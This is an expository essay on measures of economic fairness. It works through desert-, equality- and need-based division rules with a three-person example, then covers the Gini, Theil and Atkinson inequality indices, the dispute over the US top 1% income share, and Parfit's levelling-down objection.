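# Measures of Economic Fairness: Desert, Equality, Need and Why No Single Formula Settles What Is Fair

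## What a definition of fair distribution has to specify

Distributive justice is the part of moral and political philosophy concerned with how people should share goods and burdens, such as income, land, medical care, taxes and chores. Economists study the same question in welfare economics and fair division. People in these fields disagree about what a fair share is. Some mean an equal share, others a share earned by work, and others a share big enough to live on.

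A *distribution* is a list of who ends up with how much of some good. A *division rule* is a formula that takes facts about people and a stock of goods and returns each person's share. Even with three people and one pile of money, sensible-looking rules give very different shares. Ana, Ben and Chloe have 1,200 coins to share, and the top half of the table lists the facts about them.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
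|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Units produced | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Coins needed to live | 200 | 300 | 700 |
| **Coins under equal shares** | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| **Coins by hours** | 400 | 600 | 200 |
| **Coins by output** | 600 | 400 | 200 |
| **Coins by need** | 200 | 300 | 700 |

The three worked 60 hours in total, so dividing the 1,200 coins by hours pays 20 coins an hour. They produced 120 units, so dividing by output pays 10 coins a unit. Their needs happen to total 1,200 coins. Ana does best when output counts, Ben when hours count and Chloe when need counts. An equal split gives none of them their best or worst result.

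Economists usually also test whether an outcome is *Pareto efficient* (after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto), meaning that no change could make anybody better off without making somebody else worse off. If each of the three wants more coins, all four divisions pass. Giving all 1,200 to Ben also passes, because the others could gain coins only if he lost some. Only a division that leaves coins in the drawer fails. Efficiency is worth having, but it gives no reason to prefer one row of the table to another.

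### Aristotle's proportion

The classic analysis dates from the fourth century BC. Aristotle, in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, argued that a just division involves at least four terms, two people and two shares, and that the shares must stand in the same ratio as the people. With A and B for the people and C and D for what they get:

A : B = C : D

A and B stand for some measure of each person's worth, such as hours of work. If Ana works 20 hours and Ben works 30, giving Ana 400 coins and Ben 600 is just by that measure, because both ratios are 2 to 3. Adding each person's coins to their hours gives 420 and 630, which is also 2 to 3, so the division preserves their relative standing. An unjust division breaks the ratio, giving one person too much of the good and the other too little. The reverse holds for burdens, since a smaller evil counts as a larger good.

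For any number of people, the same idea becomes a general formula, in which w is each person's score for worth:

share of person *i* = total × w*ᵢ* ÷ (sum of everybody's w)

If w is hours, the formula gives the division by hours. If w is output or need, it gives the rows for those measures. If w is 1 for everybody, the shares are equal, so equality is a special case of proportion.

Aristotle wrote that quarrels start when equals get unequal shares or unequals get equal ones. He thought everyone agrees that shares should follow merit in some sense, but that people disagree about what merit is. Supporters of democracy take it to be the status of a free citizen, supporters of oligarchy take it to be wealth or noble birth, and supporters of aristocracy take it to be excellence.

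### Six formulas and their blanks

In *The Idea of Justice and the Problem of Argument*, an English collection that opens with an essay of 1945, the Belgian philosopher Chaïm Perelman (1963) set out six formulas in common use. One gives everyone the same, and the others give according to merit, works, needs, rank or legal entitlement. Merit here means moral worth, including intentions and sacrifices, while works means results alone. Rank sorts people into classes, such as officers and privates, with separate rules for each. Legal entitlement is whatever the law of the land grants, so it varies between legal codes.

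Perelman found that each of the six formulas picks out one characteristic as the one that counts and requires the same treatment for people who are alike in it. He called this formal justice, and its familiar version is "treat like cases alike". All four divisions of the coins satisfy it. An earlier writer, P. de Tourtoulon, had suggested that the formulas are all steps toward perfect equality, an ideal nobody can reach in practice. Perelman rejected this because partial versions of one ideal should follow from one another, or at least fit together, and these formulas contradict one another. For example, Chloe gets 700 coins by need but 200 by output.

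To produce a number, a definition of fair distribution has to specify at least four things: which people it covers, over what period, which good is being distributed, and on what basis.

A definition first has to specify who is included, because "to each the same" does not identify who "each" is. Perelman's example is Sparta, where the ruling class applied strict equality among its own members but would never have considered extending it to the rest of the population. The egalitarian formula there served to hold a privileged group together. In the workshop, if a fourth person who swept the floor counts as one of the group, equal shares drop from 400 coins to 300.

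The period matters just as much, though people rarely state it. Suppose the table describes one week. The next week there are another 1,200 coins and Ana again works 20 hours, but Ben and Chloe swap, so he works 10 and she works 30. If they are paid by the hour, Ben gets 600 coins and then 200, Chloe gets 200 and then 600, and Ana gets 400 both times. Someone who believes in equal shares will object to each week taken alone, but not to the two weeks together, because all three have received 800.

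Settling the basis takes more than naming a formula. Perelman counts wages by the hour and wages by the piece as two applications of "according to works", but Ana and Ben get 400 and 600 coins if paid by the hour, and 600 and 400 if paid by the piece. The definition also needs a scale. If we can say only that Ana's contribution ranks above Ben's and Ben's above Chloe's, then 410, 400 and 390 coins respect the ranking as well as 600, 400 and 200 do. People also tend not to notice that they have chosen a basis. The economist Kenneth Arrow shared the view that talents are a common asset whose benefits everyone should share. In *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973), he reported how hard it was to persuade beginning students that the opposite principle, that people are entitled to what they create, is not self-evident.

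### Which good to compare

Finally, a definition has to specify how to measure each person's share. Money may seem the obvious measure when money is what is being divided, but people want it for what it does for them, and the same sum does more for some than for others. So perhaps a fair division should be judged by *welfare*, how well a person's life goes. On this argument, resources are valuable only so far as they produce welfare, so equalising bank balances mistakes the means for the end. *What Is Equality?* (Dworkin, 1981) takes the argument seriously but ultimately rejects it.

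Dworkin's test case is a rich man writing a will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one wants to go into politics, one is a poet with modest needs and one is a sculptor who works in costly materials. If he wants them to have equal welfare, he must leave them unequal sums. That seems right for the blind child but wrong for the playboy, who would get a larger legacy because he needs champagne to be as content as other people are with beer. The politician and the sculptor fall somewhere in between. Dworkin concluded that people should have equal resources.

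In *Equality of What?*, the economist Amartya Sen (1979) imagined a disabled person who gets half as much welfare from any given income as someone else does. Suppose the two share 1,200 coins and, for illustration, that welfare rises with the square root of income. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total welfare, would give the disabled person 240 coins and the other person 960, because the other person gets more welfare from the same income. Someone who wants equal welfare would give the disabled person 960 and the other person 240. Someone who wants equal incomes would give each of them 600.

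Sen found the utilitarian answer perverse because it makes the disabled person worse off twice over. He accepted that disabled people might well gain more than others from extra money, in which case the utilitarian would favour them too, but he argued that nothing guarantees this.

The third answer resembles that of the philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) set off much of this debate. Rawls compared people by their *primary goods*, the things a rational person wants whatever else they want: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions of self-respect. His difference principle, which gives priority to the worst off, uses primary goods to identify them. On this measure, nobody gets extra money for having expensive tastes, which Rawls thought was right because he held citizens responsible for their own ends. The problem is that nobody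 gets extra money for having a disability either. Rawls defended leaving such cases aside because he thought hard cases distract our moral perception. Sen replied that hard cases exist and that the variation goes far beyond them, since people differ in health, climate, working conditions and even body size, which affects what they must spend on food and clothes.

Equal welfare gives a disabled person extra help only if they are less happy than others. Sen imagined a disabled person who is as happy as anyone else because of a sunny disposition, low expectations or a religious faith that makes the hardship bearable. This person has no shortfall in welfare or primary goods but still can't get about. Sen concluded that we should compare *basic capabilities*, meaning what people are actually able to do, such as move around, meet their nutritional needs, be clothed and sheltered, and take part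 in the life of the community.

In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989) described a man whose legs are paralysed and who needs an expensive wheelchair. The man can move his arms better than most people can, but afterwards they hurt badly, and only an expensive medicine stops the pain. Egalitarians would buy him the wheelchair without first asking how unhappy he is, so they care about more than welfare. They would also buy him the medicine, although he has no trouble moving his arms, so they care about more than resources and abilities. Cohen's own proposal, equal access to "advantage", covers both. He admitted that it is an awkward mixture and hoped that somebody would find a more basic currency.

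An argument of Dworkin's suggests that we cannot always settle what to measure before arguing about fairness. Jack and Jill are equal in health, money, enjoyment and success at work. Jack thinks any busy ordinary life is full of value, while Jill, who is more demanding, thinks such a life is close to failure. She would give her life a lower score than he gives his, yet hardly anyone would move money from him to her because of it. For the scores to matter, they would have to reflect what each can *reasonably* regret, and nobody can reasonably regret not having more than a fair share. So this measure of welfare already contains a theory of fair shares. Cohen objected that this theory might itself be about welfare, for instance that shares are fair when everyone has an equal opportunity for it. That seems correct, so Dworkin's argument does not by itself establish equality of resources. It still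 makes the choice of measure look like a moral decision rather than a technical preliminary.

### The index problem

Primary goods and capabilities both come in several kinds, which makes it hard to compare people's overall shares. In *The Indexing Problem*, Wolff (2022) asks which of two arrangements a rational person should choose if one offers more opportunity but less wealth. Rawls needed an *index*, a single number that combines a person's various goods, and an index needs weights. If Ana has 600 coins and 2 free days, and Chloe has 400 coins and 5 free days, Ana is better off if a free day counts for less than about 67 coins, and Chloe is better off if it counts for more.

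Rawls hoped to reduce the problem of weighting different primary goods in an index. Fleurbaey (2006), in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma*, quotes his reasoning that better-off people usually have more of every good, so weights matter only within the worst-off group, where one can ask which combination a representative member would prefer. Fleurbaey also quotes Arrow's objection that with more than one primary good, the weighting is in principle as hard as comparing people's welfare, which the index was meant to avoid. Gibbard (1979), in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle*, judged Rawls's directions for building the index inadequate and proposed a version of the difference principle that does without one. Sen granted that basic capabilities have a comparable problem, and expected the weights to depend on the culture.

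Even the easy part of Rawls's answer, that someone with more of everything is better off, runs into trouble once people's tastes differ. Fleurbaey proved this in general, and a small case is enough to see it. A bread lover counts one loaf as worth three bottles of wine. A wine lover counts one bottle as worth three loaves. Now follow four comparisons:

1. The bread lover with 2 loaves and 11 bottles is better off than the wine lover with 1 loaf and 10 bottles, having more of both.
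2. The wine lover is better off with 1 loaf and 10 bottles than with 11 loaves and 2 bottles, by the wine lover's own preference.
3. The wine lover with 11 loaves and 2 bottles is better off than the bread lover with 10 loaves and 1 bottle, having more of both.
4. The bread lover is better off with 10 loaves and 1 bottle than with 2 loaves and 11 bottles, by the bread lover's own preference.

These comparisons are circular, because they imply that the bread lover with 2 loaves and 11 bottles is better off than in that same position. We therefore have to give up either "more of everything" or respect for people's own preferences in at least some cases.

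Fleurbaey favoured keeping the preferences and applying the other principle only among bundles that contain the goods in one fixed proportion. If the reference pack is one loaf and one bottle, each person is ranked by the number of packs that would satisfy them exactly as well as what they have. The bread lover with 10 loaves and 1 bottle gets 7.75 packs and the wine lover with 11 loaves and 2 bottles gets 4.25, so the wine lover counts as worse off despite having more of both. This method removes the circle, but somebody has to choose the pack, and the ranking can depend on that choice. Measured in loaves alone, the figures become about 10.3 for the bread lover and 17 for the wine lover, which reverses the order.

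### Three ways to lack a formula

People who complain that nobody can compute fairness may mean any of three problems, and solving one does little to solve the others.

One complaint is that several formulas compete. Ana, Ben and Chloe know every fact in the table and can work out every row, but they may still disagree about which row is fair, and more data would not help them. In 1945 Perelman thought that reason could do little here either. If the two sides shared a wider principle, one might be able to show the other that it favoured a particular formula, but otherwise he thought we could only note the disagreement. According to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who wrote the introduction to the English collection, Perelman later softened this view, mainly because studying how people actually argue convinced him that they do reason about values. In *Justice and Justification*, twenty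 years after the first essay, he held that a rule is just when general principles justify it. He still had to ask where we get the criteria for judging, say, how useful a public service is.

Another complaint is that nobody can observe the information the formula requires. Even if everyone agreed to reward merit, someone would still have to measure intentions and sacrifices, which is why employers and examiners fall back on results. Rawls doubted that anyone could reward effort fairly, since talented people find it easier to try hard and there seems to be no way to subtract their good luck. Ben, for example, may have managed his 30 hours partly because he is strong. Cohen replied that not knowing how much of an effort deserves reward is a poor reason for rewarding none of it. Welfare is even harder to measure. Arrow asked how anyone could know other people's welfare well enough to apply a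 principle of justice to it. Cohen pointed out that even trying might be intolerable, and imagined an official from a Ministry of Equality coming to the door to ask whether the householder is unusually happy. Better measurement can ease this complaint, but not the others.

The third is that a formula, or a set of conditions on one, may have no solution. Fleurbaey proved that the index cannot meet three conditions at once: it must follow each person's own preferences, consider only how satisfied a person is with the bundle they hold, and use people's rankings but not the numbers attached to their satisfaction. Without those numbers, the index cannot distinguish two people who hold the same bundle, so it must count them as equally well off. But a bread lover is better off with a basket of loaves than with a crate of wine, and a wine lover is better off with the crate. No index can count the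 two as equally well off when both hold the basket and when both hold the crate, and also respect both preferences. At least one condition has to be dropped, and which one is again a question of values.

If the pot holds 900 coins instead of 1,200, the rule "give everyone what they need to live" does not determine how to divide the coins among Ana, Ben and Chloe, even if they know exactly what each of them needs and agree that need is what counts.

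## Measuring inequality: the Gini coefficient and its rivals

Whichever rule Ana, Ben and Chloe adopt, the result is a list of three amounts, and anyone can ask how unequal those amounts are without knowing the rule. Economists answer with an *inequality index*, a single number for how unequal a distribution is. Anyone who builds an index has to make several decisions first, some of them moral, although news reports tend to quote the numbers as if they were simple physical measurements.

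### The Lorenz curve and the Gini coefficient

The usual starting point is the *Lorenz curve*, which the American economist Max Lorenz introduced in 1905. It ranks people from poorest to richest and shows what share of all income the poorest 10%, 20% and so on hold together. If the three divide the coins equally, the poorest third hold a third of them and the graph is a straight diagonal. If they divide the coins by hours (200, 400 and 600), the poorest third hold 16.7% and the poorest two-thirds hold 50%, so the curve falls below the diagonal. If they divide by need (200, 300 and 700), the shares are 16.7% and 41.7%, and the curve falls further below it. In the United States, according to IZA World of Labor's *Measuring income inequality*, the poorest 10% of people get about 1.6% of total income and the poorest 20% get 5%.

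The *Gini coefficient* measures the size of the sag. As *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021) recounts, the Italian statistician Corrado Gini devised it in 1914, and it equals twice the area between the curve and the diagonal. There is an easier way to calculate it. Add up the gaps between every pair of people, then divide by the mean times the square of the number of people, *n*:

Gini = (sum of the gaps between all pairs) ÷ (*n*² × mean)

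For the division by hours, the gaps between pairs of people are 200, 200 and 400 coins. They add up to 800, so the Gini is 800 ÷ (9 × 400), or 0.222. For the division by need, the gaps add up to 1,000 and the Gini is 0.278. Equal shares give 0. If one person took everything, the Gini would be 0.667 among three people and almost exactly 1 in a large population. For household income after taxes and benefits, IZA World of Labor reports Ginis from 0.27 in Belgium and Norway to 0.62 in South Africa.

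Very different societies can have the same Gini. Imagine two countries with an average income of 100. In the first, half the people get nothing and the other half get 200 each. In the second, three-quarters of the people get 33 each and a quarter get 300. Both have a Gini of 0.5. IZA World of Labor treats the first country as clearly the more unequal. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, gives more weight to the top and ranks the second as more unequal, at about 1.15 compared with 1 for the first.

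### The Theil and Atkinson indices

The Dutch economist Henri Theil borrowed his index from information theory. Divide each income by the mean to get a ratio *r*, multiply *r* by its natural logarithm, and average the results:

Theil = average of (*r* × ln *r*)

For the division by hours, the ratios are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the products are −0.347, 0 and 0.608, and the index is 0.087. For the division by need, the index is 0.139. Theil values are harder to picture than a Gini coefficient, and they can exceed 1 in a large population. The index's advantage is that it splits exactly into inequality within groups and inequality between them. If Ana and Ben form one group and Chloe another, the 0.139 for the division by need consists of 0.131 between the groups and 0.008 between Ana and Ben.

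In 1920 the economist Hugh Dalton suggested that anyone measuring inequality should state the values behind the measure. Half a century passed before the British economist Tony Atkinson made this practical. Atkinson (1970), in *On the measurement of inequality*, asked what income, if everyone had it, would be exactly as good for society as the actual unequal distribution. Kaplow (2002), in *Why Measure Inequality?*, lays out the calculation in four steps:

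1. Choose a formula for how much an income of *y* contributes to social welfare. Atkinson used *y*^(1−ε) ÷ (1−ε), or ln *y* when ε is 1. The number ε (epsilon) is the *inequality-aversion parameter*. At 0, an extra coin counts the same whoever gets it. The higher ε is, the more it matters that the coin goes to someone poor.
2. Add up these contributions over all the people.
3. Find the equal income that would give the same total.
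4. Divide that equal income by the mean and subtract the result from 1.

With ε at 1, the equal income is the geometric mean, here the cube root of the product of the three incomes. For the division by hours it is 363 coins, so the index is 1 − 363/400, or 0.091. This means that the three could lose about 110 of their 1,200 coins and, by this standard, be no worse off as a group if they shared the rest equally. The same arithmetic applies to a gamble with equal chances of 200, 400 or 600 coins. Someone whose utility is the logarithm of their coins would accept a guaranteed 363 instead. Atkinson built his method on this parallel between inequality and risk.

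To see what ε means, suppose we take a small sum from someone with twice the recipient's income and part of it is lost on the way. The transfer is worth making if at least 71% of the money arrives when ε is 0.5, half when ε is 1, and a quarter when ε is 2. Values in published work usually run from 0.25 to 2, according to *Incorporating concepts of inequality and inequity into health benefits analysis*, and an infinite ε corresponds to Rawls's priority for the worst off.

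| | Equal shares | By hours | By output | By need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini | 0 | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Theil | 0 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.139 |
| Atkinson, ε = 0.5 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.068 |
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.131 |
| Atkinson, ε = 2 | 0 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 0.232 |

### The four axioms

The rows of the table differ in size but not in order because the Gini, Theil and Atkinson indices all satisfy the four axioms that economists usually require of an inequality index.

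- *Anonymity*: if people swap incomes, the index stays the same.
- *Population invariance*: if we merge a society with an exact copy of itself, the index stays the same. Two identical workshops with six workers between them still have a Gini of 0.222 when paid by the hour.
- *Scale invariance*: if everyone's income rises by the same percentage, the index stays the same.
- *The transfer principle*: if a richer person gives money to a poorer one, and the recipient is still the poorer of the two afterwards, the index falls. Economists also call this the Pigou–Dalton principle.

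Some popular measures satisfy the transfer principle only weakly. The Palma ratio, for example, is the total income of the richest 10% divided by that of the poorest 40%, so it doesn't change when money passes between two people in the poorest 40%.

The hours and output rules tie in every row because of anonymity. Both hand out 200, 400 and 600 coins, and they differ only in whether Ana or Ben gets the 600. So no index that satisfies anonymity can help settle a disagreement about whether to pay by the hour or by the piece.

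The transfer principle explains why the division by need scores as the most unequal. Moving from division by hours to division by need takes 100 coins from the person in the middle and gives them to the person at the top. Any index that obeys the principle must rise, so replacing the Gini with another such index won't reverse the ranking of these two divisions. Yet division by need is the only one of the four that gives everybody enough to live on. Someone who thinks it fair can accept the arithmetic and still say that gaps in coins are the wrong thing to measure. Some economists have built indices that compare people's incomes with fair shares instead of equal ones, and poverty indices measure only how far people fall below a poverty line.

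### When Lorenz curves cross

Atkinson showed that if two distributions have the same mean and the Lorenz curve of one lies above the other's, or touches it without crossing, the one with the higher curve has greater social welfare under every welfare formula that rises with transfers from richer to poorer. If the curves cross, some of these formulas rank one distribution higher and some the other. Kaplow adds an equivalent condition: one distribution ranks higher under every such formula exactly when a series of transfers from richer to poorer people can produce it from the other. All indices that satisfy the four axioms must therefore agree when the curves do not cross, and may disagree when they do.

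The World Bank's handbook *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* gives a small example with six people, whose incomes are in thousands of dollars:

| | Incomes | Gini | Atkinson, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List X | 4, 5, 6, 7, 14, 16 | 0.282 | 0.127 |
| List Y | 3.4, 6.1, 6, 6.5, 14, 16 | 0.280 | 0.132 |

X is slightly more unequal by the Gini coefficient, but Y is by the Atkinson index. The two lists have the same total, and X becomes Y if the person with 5 receives 0.6 from the person with 4 and 0.5 from the person with 7. By the transfer principle, the first transfer raises inequality and the second lowers it, but the principle gives no way to weigh one against the other. These opposing transfers make the Lorenz curves cross. The poorest person has 7.7% of the total in X and 6.5% in Y, while the poorest two have 17.3% in X and 18.1% in Y.

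The indices give the two gifts different weights. The Gini depends on the sum of the gaps between pairs, which is 88 in X and 87.4 in Y, so it ranks Y as marginally more equal. In the Atkinson index, a loss counts for more when the loser is poorer, and the poorest person has lost 15% of a small income, so X ranks as more equal. The Theil index also ranks X as more equal, at 0.134 against 0.137 for Y.

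Even people who agree to use Atkinson's index can rank distributions differently if they choose different values of ε. Kaplow imagines a change in which a person on the median income loses $2, while a person on three-quarters of the median and a person on twice the median gain $1 each. Total income stays the same. If ε is 1, inequality rises because the index gives the middle person's loss more weight than the other two gains combined. If ε is 2, the poorer person's gain counts for so much that inequality falls. The result changes at an ε of about 1.9. Real policies often have this pattern of gains and losses. Kaplow mentions a flatter income tax, which may raise taxes on the middle class and lower them for both the rich and the poor.

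When Atkinson applied his index to international data, the ranking of countries depended heavily on the value of ε. Trends within one country can also depend on the choice of index. In survey data on American households, the Gini rose steadily from the late 1960s to the early 2000s, but the variance of the logarithm of income, which gives more weight to the bottom of the distribution, peaked around 1994 and then began to fall.

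Kaplow thinks someone who wants to judge policies should stop at step 2 of Atkinson's procedure, which already gives the level of social welfare. Steps 3 and 4 only remove the information about average income. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe could either have 100 coins each or have 200, 400 and 600. The Atkinson index is 0 in the first case and 0.091 in the second, although everybody has more coins in the second. A country may score well because it has helped its poor, or because it has destroyed the wealth of its rich in a way that also hurt the poor. Kaplow also suspects that people trust inequality scores more than welfare scores because inequality scores look objective, which is a mistake when they are calculated from a welfare formula.

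This seems right about choosing policies, at least if inequality matters only through its effect on such a welfare total. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself might want it reported separately. Kaplow also allows that indices are useful for description, for instance in studying whether inequality affects economic growth, and says the best index then depends on the theory being tested.

### Ratios or differences

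Scale invariance is the most open to dispute of the four axioms. If Ana, Ben and Chloe get 200, 400 and 600 coins this year and 400, 800 and 1,200 next year, the Gini stays at 0.222, but the gap between the top and the bottom doubles from 400 coins to 800. If each of them instead gets 400 more coins next year, making 600, 800 and 1,000, the gap stays at 400 and the Gini halves to 0.111.

In the 1970s, the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm distinguished two views of inequality. On the *relative* view, which he called rightist, inequality stays the same when everyone's income changes by the same percentage. On the *absolute* view, which he called leftist, it stays the same when everyone's income changes by the same amount. As *Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* explains, the Gini and Atkinson indices are relative and the Kolm–Pollak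 index is absolute. Ebert (1997), in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, also describes intermediate views, on which a rise that is partly proportional and partly equal leaves inequality unchanged, and "ultra-rightist" views. On one ultra-rightist view, incomes of 2,000 and 4,000 are as unequal as incomes of 3,000 and 7,000, even though the richer person has gained by the larger percentage.

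Whether inequality is measured as a ratio or a difference can decide whether a gap is closing. *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* (Harper, King and colleagues, 2010) compares prostate cancer deaths among Black and white men in the United States between 1990 and 2005. Death rates fell for both groups. The Black rate went from 2.18 to 2.38 times the white rate, a rise in inequality of roughly 16% by the paper's method, but the difference between the rates fell by 26%, from 42.3 deaths per 100,000 men to 31.3. Obesity showed the opposite pattern, with the ratio shrinking while the difference grew. Between the late 1970s and the early 1990s, the obesity rate rose from 13.8% to 24.1% among less educated men and from 8.6% to 17.1% among more educated men.

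Harper and colleagues take the cancer case to an extreme by imagining a treatment that cut the 2005 rates from 54 and 22.7 to 2.2 and 1.0. The ratio would be 2.2, slightly higher than in 1990, though hardly anyone would call the result a step backwards. They conclude that a person who reports only the ratio has implicitly decided that equality matters regardless of how many people die. That is a little strong, since a person might report only the ratio out of habit, but the example shows why the difference should be reported with it.

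In the early 1990s, Yoram Amiel and Frank Cowell began using questionnaires to ask people outside economics how they judge inequality, and other researchers followed. Summing up these studies, Ebert reports that the relative, absolute and intermediate views each had some supporters, and that a few respondents held even the extreme versions. Answers also depended on how much money was involved, so the same person might think in ratios about low incomes and in differences about high ones, or the reverse. Popular opinion therefore doesn't justify scale invariance, a property of the relative indices that most economists use.

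### What counts as income: the dispute over the American top 1%

How incomes are measured can matter more than which index is applied to them. *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), from the US Congressional Budget Office, estimates that the top 1% of households' share of income before transfers and taxes rose from 9% in 1979 to 18% in 2022. The office counts profits from selling assets as income. Those profits fell sharply in 2022 from a record high in 2021, and largely for that reason the office reports that inequality decreased in 2022. Gerald Auten and David Splinter instead measure national income, the total in a country's economic accounts, which excludes such profits. They found that after-tax inequality increased in 2022, when pandemic relief ended.

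Auten and Splinter are also in a larger dispute with Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. Both teams begin with tax returns and then try to account for all of national income. According to Gale, Sabelhaus and Thorpe's *Measuring Income Inequality*, the Piketty team found that the top 1%'s share of income after taxes and transfers rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019, while Auten and Splinter found that it rose from 8% to 9%. Auten and Splinter (2024) argue in *Income Inequality in the United States* that tax returns alone give a biased picture, because tax rules and households have changed over the decades and much income never appears on a return.

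The teams agree about the income that does appear. The top 1%'s share of it, leaving out profits on asset sales, roughly doubled between 1979 and 2019. But in 2019 this was only 58% of national income, and nobody can simply look up who received the other 42%. In a comment published in August 2026, Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2026), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, put the top 1%'s pretax share at 19.0% in 2019, against Auten and Splinter's 13.8%. They traced about 70% of that gap to six kinds of income:

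| Income missing from individual tax returns, 2019 | Share of national income | Part given to the top 1% by Piketty and colleagues | Part given to the top 1% by Auten and Splinter | Effect on the top 1%'s share, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership profits exempt through depreciation | 2.2% | 65% | 11% | 1.2 |
| Exempt profits of S-corporations | 1.7% | 56% | 28% | 0.5 |
| Income hidden from the tax authorities | 4.6% | 28% | 11% | 0.8 |
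| Earnings inside retirement accounts | 6.7% | 10% | 6% | 0.3 |
| Profits that ordinary companies keep | 3.1% | 33% | 28% | 0.2 |
| Sales taxes, excises and tariffs | 6.6% | 19% | 7% | 0.8 |

Each effect is the item's size multiplied by the disagreement about it. For partnerships, that is 2.2% times the difference between 65% and 11%, or 1.2 points.

The partnership row depends on how researchers assign income that is missing from tax returns. American tax law lets a business write off a machine or a building faster than it wears out, so the owners' taxable profit is lower than their real profit. Government statisticians add the difference back into national income without recording whose it is. Piketty and colleagues assigned it to people who reported partnership losses, and then to people who reported partnership profits. Auten and Splinter divided it in proportion to the depreciation and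 similar write-offs on individual returns. Only 5% of those write-offs come from partnerships, and most of the rest belong to sole proprietors such as ride-share drivers and small shopkeepers.

In 2025 Auten and Splinter replied to an earlier version of the comment. They argued that their critics relied on "back-of-the-envelope" estimates and unsuitable tax return data, and that their own method better fitted the actual distribution of partnership depreciation. On this item, the critics seem to have the stronger case. By the critics' calculation, all of the excess arises in partnerships, and the top 1% still received between 55% and 72% of it when they varied their assumptions. A register linking every American business to its ultimate owners would settle the matter, but none exists.

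No register would settle some of the other disagreements. Auten and Splinter add sales taxes to the pretax income of the people who pay them, so someone who earns nothing but spends a government benefit has a positive pretax income. For after-tax income, they allocate half of government spending on things like defence, police and schools equally, at about $4,500 per person in 2019. Piketty and colleagues allocate this spending in proportion to people's other income, which leaves inequality unchanged. This choice alone changes the top 1%'s after-tax share by 1.4 points. It depends on whether a poor family receives as much from the army as a rich one, and Piketty and colleagues themselves describe the after-tax disagreements as matters of definition. Between 1979 and 2019, the top 1%'s after-tax share rose by 6.6 points on their figures and by 1.4 on Auten and Splinter's. Applying all eight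 adjustments that Piketty and colleagues propose increases Auten and Splinter's estimate of the rise to 5.3 points.

The gap in findings has narrowed a little for the most recent years. In their 2025 update, *Income Inequality in the United States: Extensions and Updates*, Auten and Splinter find that the top 1%'s shares of income before and after tax each grew by another percentage point between 2019 and 2022. They still find that the after-tax share rose by no more than one point between 1962 and 2019.

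In *Measuring Income and Income Inequality*, Clarke and Kopczuk (2025) do not choose a single best measure. They argue that any comprehensive definition of income requires controversial choices. The standard definition, by the economists Robert Haig and Henry Simons, is what a person consumes plus any change in their wealth over a period. Applied strictly, it might include unpaid housework, and it could be extended to leisure, sleep and health. Haig thought that income would ideally be a flow of satisfactions, which is close to what the previous section called welfare, but he used money because satisfactions are too hard to measure.

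The Haig–Simons definition also leaves open how long the period should be, though tax systems normally use a year. Clarke and Kopczuk point out that a student's low income this year is not necessarily unfair. Larrimore and Splinter (2026), in *Income Mobility of the Top One Percent*, found that a third of the people in the top 1% leave it after a year and two-thirds after a decade. When they measured income over two decades instead of one year, the top 1%'s recent share of the income on tax returns was more than a tenth lower. In the workshop, when Ben and Chloe swap hours from one week to the next, the Gini of their pay by the hour falls from 0.222 in each week to 0 for the fortnight.

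## Equality, or priority for the worse off

People who agree about how unequal a distribution is may still disagree about whether the inequality is bad, and why. Some object to it only because of its effects. Inequality can cause conflict and envy, wear down the self-respect of people at the bottom and put some people in the power of others. A utilitarian can object on all these grounds, but would have no objection if inequality had no bad effects. Someone who holds an *egalitarian view*, as the term is used here, thinks it is in itself bad or unfair for some to have less than others.

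In *Equality or Priority?*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1995) used an imaginary case to separate concern for equality from priority for the worse off. The world's population is divided into two halves that do not know of each other, perhaps because nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. In one version, half the people have a welfare level of 100 and half have 200. In the other, everybody has 140. Each extra unit on this scale is an equal benefit to whoever receives it. The unequal world has the higher average, 150, and its inequality can't cause envy or domination. So anyone who thinks the equal world is better because the other is unequal must hold that inequality is bad in itself.

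If inequality is bad in itself, it is hard to see why it should not be bad between people who know nothing of each other or live in different eras. It would be bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are. Some people mind inequality only within one community, and Parfit suspected that they really object to injustice, meaning something that somebody has done wrong. He called their view *deontic*, and used *telic* for the view that inequality makes an outcome worse however it arose. Suppose we are about to share out some goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly. Telic egalitarians have a reason to gather them up and start again, but some deontic egalitarians do not, because nobody has acted unfairly.

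### The levelling-down objection

Hardly any egalitarian cares about equality alone. Given a choice between everybody at 150 and a world with half at 199 and half at 200, most would take the slight inequality for the sake of the extra welfare. The levelling-down objection applies even to these moderate people. It runs as follows:

1. Inequality is in itself bad.
2. If something is in itself bad, then an outcome without it is better in at least one respect, however it came to disappear.
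3. One way for inequality to disappear is for the better off to fall to the level of everyone else, which benefits nobody.
4. So levelling down makes the outcome better in at least one respect.
5. But levelling down does not make anything better in any respect.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other, so an egalitarian has to reject one of the steps, and the objectors say it should be step 1. Their standard example is a world where half the people are blind. Blinding the rest would remove the inequality. Egalitarians can say that this would be monstrous and far worse overall, but the objectors insist that it would not be better in any respect.

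People object here to a loss that helps no one, not to taking from the better off. Parfit also imagined a world in which one of every pair of twins is blind at birth, and he was inclined to approve of surgeons moving one eye from the sighted twin to the blind one.

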